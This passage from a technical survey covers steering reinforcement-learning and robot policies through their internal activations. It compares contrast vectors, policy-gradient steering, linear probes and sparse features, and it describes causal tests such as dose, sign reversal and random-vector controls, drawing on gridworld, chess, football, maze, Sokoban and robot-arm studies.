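B gets the highest score, although it rises with speed in two splits and falls with speed in the other, because the score discards the sign in each split before averaging. Anyone who assigned B to a key wouldn't know whether to raise or lower it to increase speed. Averaging first and then discarding the sign would cut B's score to 0.22 before any penalty for spread. The flaw matters less for Das and colleagues, whose learned controller adjusts its edits to the situation.

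There are two ways to edit a feature. Das and colleagues change the chosen features, rebuild the whole layer from the list, and put it back into the policy. This also inserts the autoencoder's errors, even when the edit is zero. On OpenVLA, those errors were about a fifth of the variance in the activations. The other way keeps the original activations and adds only the difference that the edit makes, $h + W_D(\ell' - \ell)$, where $\ell'$ is the edited list, so an edit of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

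### Two routes from one square

Contrast vectors and correlation scores, like frequency matches, can pick out activations that accompany a behaviour without causing it. Poupart and colleagues built a small example in which such methods fail for this reason.

The environment is a three-by-three grid with the middle square blocked. The agent starts at the middle of the left side and has to reach the middle of the right side. The routes over the top and along the bottom each take four moves. A trained policy took the upper route 43 percent of the time. The task was to make the policy prefer one route without changing its weights.

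At the start square the agent has the same observation whichever way it is about to go. The policy has no memory, so the same observation always produces the same activations. The contrast at the moment of choice is therefore

$$h^{\text{upper}} - h^{\text{lower}} = h - h = 0.$$

The policy goes up on some runs and down on others only because it samples its action from the probabilities it computes. This sampling happens after the last activation is computed, so no activation contains the result.

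In practice, people average over whole episodes, which gives a non-zero vector, but all of it comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing a route. The remaining moves are right, right and down on the upper route, and right, right and up on the lower one. If the activations mostly reflect the next move, the rightward moves cancel and the contrast for "upper route" becomes "down rather than up", which pushes the agent the wrong way at the start square. This may be why contrast vectors did slightly worse than no intervention in both directions, though the differences are within the variation between runs.

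| Method | Upper route, when steering up | Lower route, when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrast vector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Poupart and colleagues also tried two more elaborate methods that start from the same sorted examples. K-Steer trains a classifier on the activations and follows its gradient, while COAST keeps the patterns typical of wanted examples and suppresses those typical of unwanted ones. On the upper route, K-Steer reached 0.45 and COAST reached 0.49. Even a better classifier can't separate the two classes when they are identical at the decisive moment.

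### Policy Gradient Steering

The method that did work, Policy Gradient Steering, asks how the activations would have to change to make a given action more likely. The person supplies a temporary reward, here +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower. For each recorded step, the method computes the gradient of the log probability of the action taken, with respect to the activations. It weights this gradient by the return $G_t$, the discounted sum of rewards from that step on, less a baseline $b$ such as the average return. The steering vector is the average over all steps:

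$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$$

This is the usual formula for training a policy by reinforcement, except that the gradient is taken with respect to activations and not weights.

The start square shows why it works. Take the last hidden layer, and let each action's score be a weighted sum of activations, with weights $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$. Ignore the other two moves, which are rare there. With a probability of 0.43 for going up, the gradients are

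$$\nabla_h \log\pi(\text{up}) = 0.57\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}}), \qquad \nabla_h \log\pi(\text{down}) = -0.43\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}}).$$

Given one demonstration of each route and a baseline of zero, multiplying the gradients by +1 and −1 and averaging them gives $0.5\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}})$, the direction that makes "up" more likely than "down". The activations were the same in both demonstrations, but the gradients differed because they depend on the actions. With one real demonstration per route, the method again reached 0.82, while contrast vectors stayed at 0.40.

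The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because Policy Gradient Steering changed both hidden layers while the contrast methods changed only the second. But the extra layer doesn't explain the gap, since Poupart and colleagues still got 0.81 in a separate test that restricted Policy Gradient Steering to the second layer. More data didn't reliably help. The upper-route probability was 0.86 with 20 recorded runs, 0.72 with 32 and 0.85 with 64.

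### Setting the strength

A longer vector or a larger $\alpha$ changes the policy more, and past some point it will break. Poupart and colleagues set the strength with a budget on how far the action probabilities may move. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate:

$$D(\pi,\tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

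For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength:

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h\log\pi\;\nabla_h\log\pi^\top\big]$$

Setting this equal to a budget $\varepsilon$ gives $\alpha = \sqrt{2\varepsilon / (v^\top F v)}$. Doubling the budget multiplies the strength by about 1.4. In the gridworld, a budget of 0.1 produced a measured divergence of 0.097, close to what the approximation predicts, and an upper-route probability of 0.80.

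However, the budget is an average over recorded situations. If we treat the start square as a choice between two routes, raising the probability of one from 0.43 to 0.80 means a divergence of about 0.33 there. The average stays near 0.1 because the policy changes much less elsewhere. This is ideal for choosing a route. For a walking robot, a small average could hide a large change at the instant a foot lands, so it would be wise to check the maximum too.

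The vector also pushes the agent the same way in every square. At the start, it raised the probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73. In the top right corner, where the agent should move down to the goal, it lowered the probability of doing so from 0.93 to 0.75, and the agent tried to move up more often. The average path grew from 4.36 to 4.54 moves.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why one fixed steering direction may not suit every state. Someone steering a robot usually cares about a future quantity, such as the height an object will reach, and the same change of action can affect that quantity differently in different states. In the paper's theory, the steering direction is therefore a function of the state, $v(x)$. A single stored vector approximates this function well where the required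 push stays roughly the same.

### Would memory help?

Many policies have memory, so two visits to the same square can produce different activations. This doesn't help at the first fork of an episode, because the histories are also the same, so the contrast is still zero and the random draw still comes after the activations. Memory helps only if something earlier in the episode differed and influenced the choice.

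*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that illustrates both cases. The agent plays a game in which it sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. It can infer the rule only from whether the game accepts each move, and its transformer network has access to the last eight rounds. After supervised pretraining and reinforcement learning, the frozen policy typically tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move.

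Suppose an experimenter groups the agent's first moves by the hidden rule, using the same boards for both rules, and compares the average activations. The agent has no information about the rule yet, so the contrast between the averages is zero. After the game's first reply, the contrast won't be zero because the histories differ. It might be useful for controlling the agent, since the reply makes the agent switch. This is a prediction, because Tan and colleagues recorded the activations without changing them.

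In the same agent, a contrast in activations can reflect a real difference but appear too late to use for control. The agent outputs a move in pieces, first the column, then the row, then the bucket, and each piece becomes an input for the next. By the time it picks a bucket, its activations reflect which object it has already chosen, so an experimenter could read that choice there but couldn't change it.

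The argument also does not apply to policies that refine random noise into a motion, for a different reason. The noise is an input to the network, so two runs from the same observation have different activations before the motion is determined. A contrast vector could therefore capture something that causes the choice of motion.

### Combining vectors in chess

A person who wants several controls needs vectors that still work when added together. Poupart and colleagues tested this on Maia-1500, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players rated 1500. They made one vector each for forks, pins and skewers. In a fork, one piece attacks two others. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. A skewer is a pin with the more valuable piece in front. Each vector came from 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the correct move and a budget of 0.1.

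On new puzzles, a single steering vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Fine-tuning gave almost the same results. The three vectors contain 1,152 numbers in total, compared with 663,552 for the fine-tuned weights.

Each tactic thus improved more with the other two vectors present than alone, which Poupart and colleagues describe as constructive. Overlap between the vectors could also explain this. Their divergences would add up to 0.3 if the three vectors had independent effects on the policy, whereas three identical vectors would act as one vector at triple strength, with a divergence of 0.9. The measured value was 0.69. Under the quadratic approximation, this corresponds to an average overlap of about 0.65 between pairs of vectors, on a scale where 1 means identical.

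So the vectors may share a large component that represents something like "look for the tactical move", and adding them together strengthens it. The approximation is rough for changes this big. Applying the fork vector alone with a budget of 0.69 would test this, by showing whether forks improve as much as they do with all three vectors.

The choice of layer mattered a lot. A vector in the earliest block gave the strongest single-tactic result, while one in the final policy head gave about a quarter of that gain. Combining the three vectors in the policy head made the network perform slightly worse than it did without steering. This fits the earlier point that an edit to the last hidden layer has nearly the same effect in every situation.

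### Mixed results in football

The simulated football test was harder because a team's passes depend on several players and on the opponents. Poupart and colleagues took a frozen policy that presses its opponents and rarely passes. They rewarded completed passes and gave every method a budget of about 0.1.

| Method | Passes attempted per match | Passes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 | 6.0 |
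| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| LoRA (a compact set of weight changes) | 56.4 | 32.0 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 64.0 | 29.8 |

The effect on passing is large even though matches varied a lot. Goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, well within the noise, so there is no sign the extra passing helped the team win.

Results were less encouraging in a wider test, where Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passes, regained possession and shots in each of four teams, using each team's own matches as data. The average rose in five of the twelve combinations of team and behavior and fell in seven. One team's completed passes fell from 70 to 28 with a vector meant to increase them. Most of the other changes were small compared with the variation between matches.

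A likely difficulty is deciding which action deserves credit. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.25, which credits an action almost entirely with what happens in the next few steps, the pressing team completed 29.8 passes, up from 7.4. With the same reward but $\gamma = 1$, which credits every action with all later passes in the match, the team completed 7.2. Using the method on a robot would probably require tuning $\gamma$ to how long an action takes to have its effect.

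### Robot arms that learned by imitation

Most recent work on steering robots through model activations uses vision-language-action models. These models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. This work is still the best evidence on how learned directions behave on physical robots.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, begin with a linear probe. It is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a quantity $\xi$ from labelled recordings:

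$$\hat\xi = W^\top h + b$$

If the prediction is within the range the person wants, they do nothing. If it is above the maximum, they add the smallest vector that brings it back:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

For example, with $W = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (1, 1)$, the prediction is 7. For a target of 2, the formula gives $u = -5\,(3,4)/25 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Adding $u$ changes the activations to $(0.4, 0.2)$ and the prediction to exactly 2. A fixed steering vector would shift every prediction by the same amount, overshooting in some situations and falling short in others.

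They tested this on $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used model for robot arms, in simulation for the wine bottle and on a physical arm for the rest:

| Preference | Unsteered | Written prompt | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Hold the full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick the banana for the blender, not the fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
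| Pick the glass for the oven, not the plastic bowl | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The last three rows come from 50 attempts per method. Steering added about 1 percent to computing time. The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction falls in the range, and the robot still grabbed the mug by its rim, with one finger inside, in a quarter of attempts.

This works even though it learns from activations recorded after the choice, as do the contrast vectors that fail in the gridworld. A plausible reason is that once the hand is moving toward a handle, the right action is to keep going the same way, so the activations that follow the choice also favour it. In the gridworld, an agent that has gone up must later come down, so the activations that follow its choice may favour the opposite direction.

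Sparse features can also steer the same model, with more caveats. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature that was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding the feature's direction throughout an episode made the arm move above the object and hover there. Another feature was active while the arm carried something to its destination. Adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. They showed each effect on three tasks.

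These features were unusual. Swann and colleagues estimate that about 97 percent of the features in the $\pi_{0.5}$ version trained on a set of simulated tasks responded to particular training episodes rather than to anything general. For a version trained on more varied real-world data, the figure was 89 percent. Both figures are approximate because they come from a classifier fitted to 30 hand-labelled features per dataset. Swann and colleagues warn that steering many of the features with a clear meaning had little effect or unpredictable effects.

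Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from averaging each camera frame's activations into one vector before training the autoencoder. When they kept the activations separate, they found features for 42 to 53 concepts per task in $\pi_{0.5}$, compared with 13 to 16 for single units. The two findings are compatible, because good features for 50 concepts can coexist with thousands that each respond to one scene, and controlling a behaviour takes only one reliable feature.

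Holding such features at a high value moved OpenVLA's arm in the predicted direction for 12 of 14 motions. A single feature raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. The feature that predicted motion along $+x$ cut the share of such steps from 36 to 6 percent. The gradient of the action with respect to the activations pointed against all nine of the predictive features checked.

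The previous section described this kind of reversal as a risk for single units, and here it was measured in a working robot policy. The finding is consistent with that of Buurmeijer and colleagues, because they edited the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that processes images and text, while the reversed features were in the part that generates the motion. A gradient can reveal such a reversal before the robot moves.

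### Choosing a method

| Method | What the person supplies | Gradients through the policy? | Data in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast vector | Examples sorted into wanted and unwanted | No | 2 demonstrations or a small batch of runs |
| Linear probe | A measurement or label for each example | No | 50 runs |
| Sparse features | Nothing for training, then measurements or labels to choose features | No | 3 to 4 million activation vectors for each OpenVLA autoencoder |
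| Policy Gradient Steering | A reward | Yes | 2 demonstrations, 40 puzzles or a few matches |

All four methods need access to the policy's activations. Policy Gradient Steering also needs action probabilities. Reinforcement learning policies usually have these because they explore by choosing actions at random.

A linear probe is the natural first choice for quantities the simulator already measures, such as speed or height, because those measurements serve as labels and the person can specify a target value. The gradient method is safer for a choice between alternatives, as in the gridworld. A sparse autoencoder makes sense when someone expects to want many different controls from the same policy, or doesn't yet know which ones.

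Making Cassie crouch would be hard for all of these methods. If the policy has only walked forward, there are no crouching examples to average into a contrast vector. A probe could learn height from the small bobbing of the body, but a crouch would be far outside the range of its data. The gradient method can reward low posture, but it can only give credit to actions the policy took, and those differ very little in height. Each method can propose a direction from such data, but someone has to test whether pushing along it makes the robot crouch.

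## Testing that a unit or direction causes the behaviour

Seeing a robot crouch in one run after stimulating a direction is weak evidence that the direction controls the robot's height. The tests below go from the simplest to the most demanding: stimulating and observing, varying the strength of the stimulation, reversing its sign, stimulating random units for comparison, measuring unwanted effects, and repeating in unseen states.

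### Information that is present and information that is used

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) splits the problem into three steps: weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. Suppose a linear probe predicts a robot's body height from a policy's activations. Height is weakly decodable if the probe is accurate on new recordings of ordinary walking. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when an experimenter changes the height, for example by placing the robot in a lower posture. According to *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026), a readout can be accurate on ordinary recordings but respond only weakly to such deliberate changes. To test steerability, the experimenter shifts the activations until the probe predicts a low height, then checks whether the policy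 acts as it would if the robot's body were actually low.

A steerable direction can still work backwards as a control, for the same reason that a unit that senses how far a robot has turned can. A direction that represents the height the policy senses passes the test, but shifting it towards "low" will probably make the robot push itself up.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) show that information can be decodable from a model's activations yet have little effect on its behaviour. They gave five vision-language-action models correct, empty, negated and several other kinds of instruction. In every model, a linear probe on the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy. The instruction's effect on the robot depended on the task. When the instruction was empty, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 100 to 96 percent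 on a set of tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, but from 98 to 12 percent on a set where the scene left the goal ambiguous. Another model, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts when instructed not to do it.

A large change in the activations isn't a reliable sign of use either. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) reversed direction words such as "left" and "right" in instructions. In the model GR00T N1.7, this had some of the largest effects on the output of any change they tried, although the overall pattern of activations stayed comparatively similar.

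Studies of other kinds of network have found mismatches between what can be read from activations and what changes behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many task variables from it, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones. In language models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that induce a task even where applying the model's own output layer to the intermediate activations doesn't reveal the relevant information. A search that starts from correlation could miss controls like these vectors.

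### A maze-solving policy

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that ran most of these tests. It used a policy, trained by other researchers, that receives a picture of a maze and chooses one of four moves or stays put. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The decision square is the square where those two routes split.

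A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of units covering the picture, so the layer has 32,768 activations. By looking at plots, Mini and colleagues picked out 11 channels in which the active units followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. They did not yet know whether these channels affected the policy's behaviour.

### Stimulate and observe

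In their first test, they ran the policy in one maze, replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the channels represent only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations should affect the policy's actions only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

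The 11 percent means the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. The 40 percent is harder to judge because even a perfect set of channels would score below 100. Two cheese positions can require the same move, and the agent sometimes heads for the corner anyway. Swapping has an advantage over picking a value by hand because each channel keeps a pattern the policy itself produced.

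Next they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, which often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. Targets were harder to reach in larger mazes and when they were far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and computed what they call the normalised path probability:

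$$P(s_t)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

The moves $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ form the shortest path from the start to the target $s_t$, and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the edited policy makes the right move at step $i$. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the policy follows the whole path, and its $t$-th root is the geometric mean probability per step, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover.

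These numbers aren't success rates, and a path can score high even when the agent is unlikely to follow it. If the agent makes 19 moves of a 20-step path correctly with probability 0.99 each, but takes the right turn at one junction with probability 0.01, the path scores 0.79, although the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of walking straight to the target. Small differences in score can also matter a lot over a long path. At 20 steps, going from 0.647 to 0.695 makes the direct walk about four times as likely. For a control that a person will use, the share of runs that reach the target would be easier to interpret.

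### Vary the dose

Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by testing strengths by hand on one maze. When they edited all 11 channels, they used +1.0 in each. Editing more channels worked better than editing one, even when the single channel got larger values, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger total edit.

A full dose test records the behaviour at many stimulation strengths. If a robot's body sinks steadily as the strength rises, a person can use the strength to choose how deeply it crouches. If nothing happens until the robot collapses, the stimulation has probably just disrupted its gait.

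In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of their intervention on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained linear probes to read the agent's plan square by square. One probe predicts whether the agent will later step onto a square and from which side. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square and which way. Each possible answer has its own direction $w$ in the space of the 32 activations that a layer keeps for that square.

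The agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. To make it take the longer one, Bush and colleagues added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the wanted move to the first square of the long route:

$$h_{x,y} \leftarrow h_{x,y} + \alpha\, w$$

Success was lower when the strength $\alpha$ was too small or too large. The researchers attribute the failures at high strength to activations far outside their normal range. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones, which fits that explanation.

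Multiplying a gradient by the size of an edit estimates the edit's full effect with little compute. Wulff and Cangelosi compared such estimates with the measured effects of real swaps and found them close for GR00T N1.7 but not for $\pi_{0.5}$. Researchers therefore still have to make the edit at full strength to measure its effect.

### Reverse the sign

Mini and colleagues also made contrast vectors for the whole layer. They made a "cheese vector" by recording the activations at the start square with the cheese in the maze and subtracting the activations without it. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect.

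The "top-right vector" is the activations for a maze edited so that its path reaches further into the top-right corner, minus the activations for the original maze. The formula in the paper's main text reverses this subtraction, which gives the vector the opposite sign. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Tuning the strength of either vector made no appreciable difference.

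The arithmetic suggests a reason. With the agent at the start square and $v = h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{none}}$,

$$h_{\text{cheese}} - v = h_{\text{none}}, \qquad h_{\text{cheese}} + v = 2h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{none}}.$$

At the start square, subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly the activations for the same maze without cheese, which the later layers can handle normally. Adding it gives activations that perhaps no maze would produce. For the top-right vector, adding gives the activations for the edited maze, and subtracting gives unfamiliar activations. In both cases, the sign that worked gave activations that a real observation produces. The match is not exact elsewhere in the maze, so this explanation is a conjecture there. If it is right, a contrast vector is most reliable for moving the policy between situations like those in the recordings.

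A person can't assume that the minus key will do the opposite of the plus key. They need to test each control in both directions, because some will work in only one.

### Stimulate random units for comparison

Disturbing a network often changes its behaviour, so an effect is weak evidence unless it is larger than that of an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. Bush and colleagues repeated their Sokoban edits with random vectors of similar length. They used 200 levels where the agent could take a longer route and 200 where it could push a box along one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

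| Edited layer | Agent detour, trained probe | Agent detour, random | Box detour, trained probe | Box detour, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors produced the agent detour about 30 percent of the time, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it, leaving only the long route. This comparison makes the 56.2 percent for box detours in layer 1 less impressive.

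The experiment needed more than one random vector for comparison because their success rates varied widely. In layer 1, the five random probes averaged 33.7 percent for the agent detour with a standard deviation of 32.7, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. An experimenter who tried only that one might have concluded that the trained probes were little better than random ones, while an experimenter who tried only a useless vector would have overestimated the trained probes.

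In the maze, Mini and colleagues repeated the swap with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer. They averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% | 0.38 points |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% | −0.06 points |

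The changes are small, probably because most squares lie in corridors where only one move makes sense. Swapping the cheese channels disturbed the policy more than swapping random ones even when the cheese was in the same place, so comparing 1.26 with 0.54 would exaggerate the role of the cheese. The last column gives a fairer comparison, and it supports the claim that these channels affect the policy by carrying the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels affected the policy only in this way.

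The clearest result against random controls comes from a physical robot arm. Grant and colleagues recorded activations in the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that generates motion while the arm did one task, then replayed them while the arm was instructed to do another. When they replayed a block-stacking recording, the arm started to stack blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they replayed the toy recording under the block-stacking instruction, the arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. Random vectors of the same length produced these behaviours in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 runs, respectively.

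### Measure unwanted effects

A control has limited use if it has unwanted side effects, such as a key that makes a robot crouch but also veer to the left. The scoring in Sokoban accounts for some side effects by counting an agent as a failure if it took the detour and then got stuck. Mini and colleagues checked whether two controls interfere with each other, and found examples where subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

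Side effects are especially easy to miss when the experimenter switches off a unit or direction. Grant and colleagues removed one sparse feature at a time from the motion-generating part of $\pi_{0.5}$. In most of its layers, this lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in 40 percent or more of the combinations of feature and task. Someone studying how the arm grasps would find many features that grasping requires, but the arm may need the same features for everything else it does. Removal can also make a feature look unimportant when the policy does use it. Across the five models, removing a feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of combinations, probably because other features carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

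For a walking robot, the check is easy because the experimenter can rerun episodes in simulation. They should compare every kinematic attribute, including those they didn't mean to change, and how often the robot falls. Averaging only the runs where the robot stays upright would hide the falls.

### Repeat in unseen states

Vectors often fail outside the conditions that produced them. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, though the top-right vector often worked in other mazes.

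Bush and colleagues designed 200 new levels in which the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor with a box. The unedited agent solved none of them unless it had extra time to compute before moving. Some edits to its plan let it solve them without the extra time. Box edits in layer 2 did no better than random vectors, even though the same kind of edit in that layer had produced 72.7 percent of the box detours. The probes read the box plan about equally well in all three layers, so their accuracy did not predict that the layer 2 edits would fail.

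Testing a control in new states can also change the experimenter's explanation of what it does. After the replay experiment on the robot arm, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the same activations. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or whatever was there. The activations caused the movement by specifying a place, though the first replay was also consistent with their meaning "fetch the toy". *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates such explanations by predicting how each swap should redirect the arm. Swapping the noun in an instruction should change which object the arm reaches for, while swapping the image can change where the arm looks for the same object.

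The result of a test on a walking robot can depend on when in the stride it is done. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated four-legged robot whose policy has 256 memory values. During steady walking, these values trace a loop once per stride. Briefly pushing the values along the loop moved the robot to a different point in its stride. The same push at a later moment, when it pointed across the loop, had almost no effect. Someone who tested only the later moment would have concluded that the direction does nothing. Holding a unit at a fixed value throughout the stride avoids that mistake, but the average effect can still hide moments when doing so is dangerous.

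Rush and colleagues also set all the memory values to zero while the robot walked. The policies that recovered poorly from shoves kept walking, which suggests that they relied mainly on their current sensor readings. In those policies, a memory unit could follow the stride perfectly without being needed for walking.

Some units matter only when the robot is disturbed, so tests during normal walking might miss them. In a follow-up study, *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) held chosen neurons at their average over a stride, then shoved the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds, usually with a force of 3.5 times its weight. They identified neurons in the memory that contribute to recovery by counting how often the robot recovered. Holding a neuron at its average is a gentler intervention than setting it to zero, which may be a value the neuron never takes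 in normal use.

### Policy Dissection under the same tests

Li and colleagues write that their driving experiment demonstrates causality and not only correlation.

| Test | What Li and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Stimulate and observe | Yes, for a simulated car and six simulated robots |
| Vary the dose | Strengths chosen by trial, or by an automatic controller in one experiment; no dose curve |
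| Reverse the sign | Described for turning and sideways movement, without measurements |
| Random units | No |
| Unwanted effects | Some described, such as flipping forward when stopping; not measured separately |
| Unseen states | Yes, on new roads and an obstacle course, with a person at the keyboard |

The causal claim is clearly right in one sense. Overwriting a unit is an intervention, so if the car slows down whenever someone does it, the stimulation causes the braking. The behaviours are also varied enough that accident is unlikely to explain them all. Stimulation made one simulated walker hop on a single leg and made another get up from a split, where it normally stayed stuck.

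The evidence for two-way control is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that one unit is enough to control lane changes to both sides, because its activation function, tanh, is symmetric. That symmetry guarantees only that the unit can output $-v$ as easily as $+v$. Later layers can still respond differently to the two values, as they did when the cheese vector was added and subtracted.

The paper's best evidence on how the strength and sign of a unit's activation affect behaviour comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. An automatic controller compared the robot's heading with a target many times a second and set the activation of one unit accordingly. The robot followed the changing target, which requires graded turns in both directions. But this policy had learned to turn on command, and the experimenters had only set the command to zero, so the unit may be part of the pathway that normally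 carries the command. The controller also keeps correcting until the heading error is gone, which would partly hide any tendency of the unit to turn the robot more weakly to one side.

The tests on new roads don't show how reliably each unit produces its intended effect, because a person who sees the car drifting can press another key. Good results show only that the person and the policy work well together. To measure each unit's reliability, an experimenter could save a set of starting states and apply the same stimulation at the same moments with nobody at the keyboard.

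The missing comparison with random units matters most, because the method's main claim is that matching frequencies finds the right units. If a random unit slows the car just as well, matching frequencies didn't help find a unit that brakes. For Cassie's backflip, the experimenters used at least three units, chose their strengths by trial and error, and set the stopping time by hand. For complicated movements like this, random sets of units should get the same amount of tuning before anyone concludes that they can't produce the movement.

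## Turning a map into usable controls

Before a person can use a unit that passes these tests to control the policy from a keyboard, someone has to decide which key stimulates it, what value to set it to, how long to hold that value, and how to return the unit to normal operation. In Policy Dissection, people made most of these decisions by trial and error while watching the robot.

### What an entry in the map contains

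The map for the driving policy has three entries. The student project for the UCLA RL Course reprints them from the code:

| Behaviour | Unit (first hidden layer) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 1 | −8.5 |
| Right lane change | 1 | 7 |
| Brake | 249 | −20 |

Without stimulation, this policy's tanh units output numbers between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues write that stimulation overwrites a unit's output. If that is literally true, the brake key makes unit 249 output −20, far outside its normal range. If the code instead inserts the value before applying tanh, the unit outputs almost exactly −1, and replacing the lane-change values of −8.5 and 7 with −85 and 70 would make almost no difference. Anyone who copies these numbers into another program has to know whether the code inserts them before or after tanh.

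An output of −20 would have a large effect on the next layer. For example, a second-layer unit might give unit 249 a weight of 0.3, while its other inputs add up to between −2 and 2, depending on the car's sensors.

| Output of unit 249 | Total input to the second-layer unit | Output of the second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.3 to 1.7 | −0.98 to 0.94 |
| −20 | −8 to −4 | −1.000 to −0.999 |

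In the first row, the second-layer unit still responds to the sensors. In the second row it is saturated, meaning it stays near −1 whatever the sensors measure. A large value ensures that the command takes effect, but it can erase information that later layers need to keep the car on the road. Saturation can't have affected every second-layer unit here, because Li and colleagues report that the car stayed in its lane while braking.

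Both lane changes use the same unit at different strengths. The matching procedure gives each unit a single coefficient $\rho$, which a person multiplies by a constant, so someone must have chosen a separate constant for each direction.

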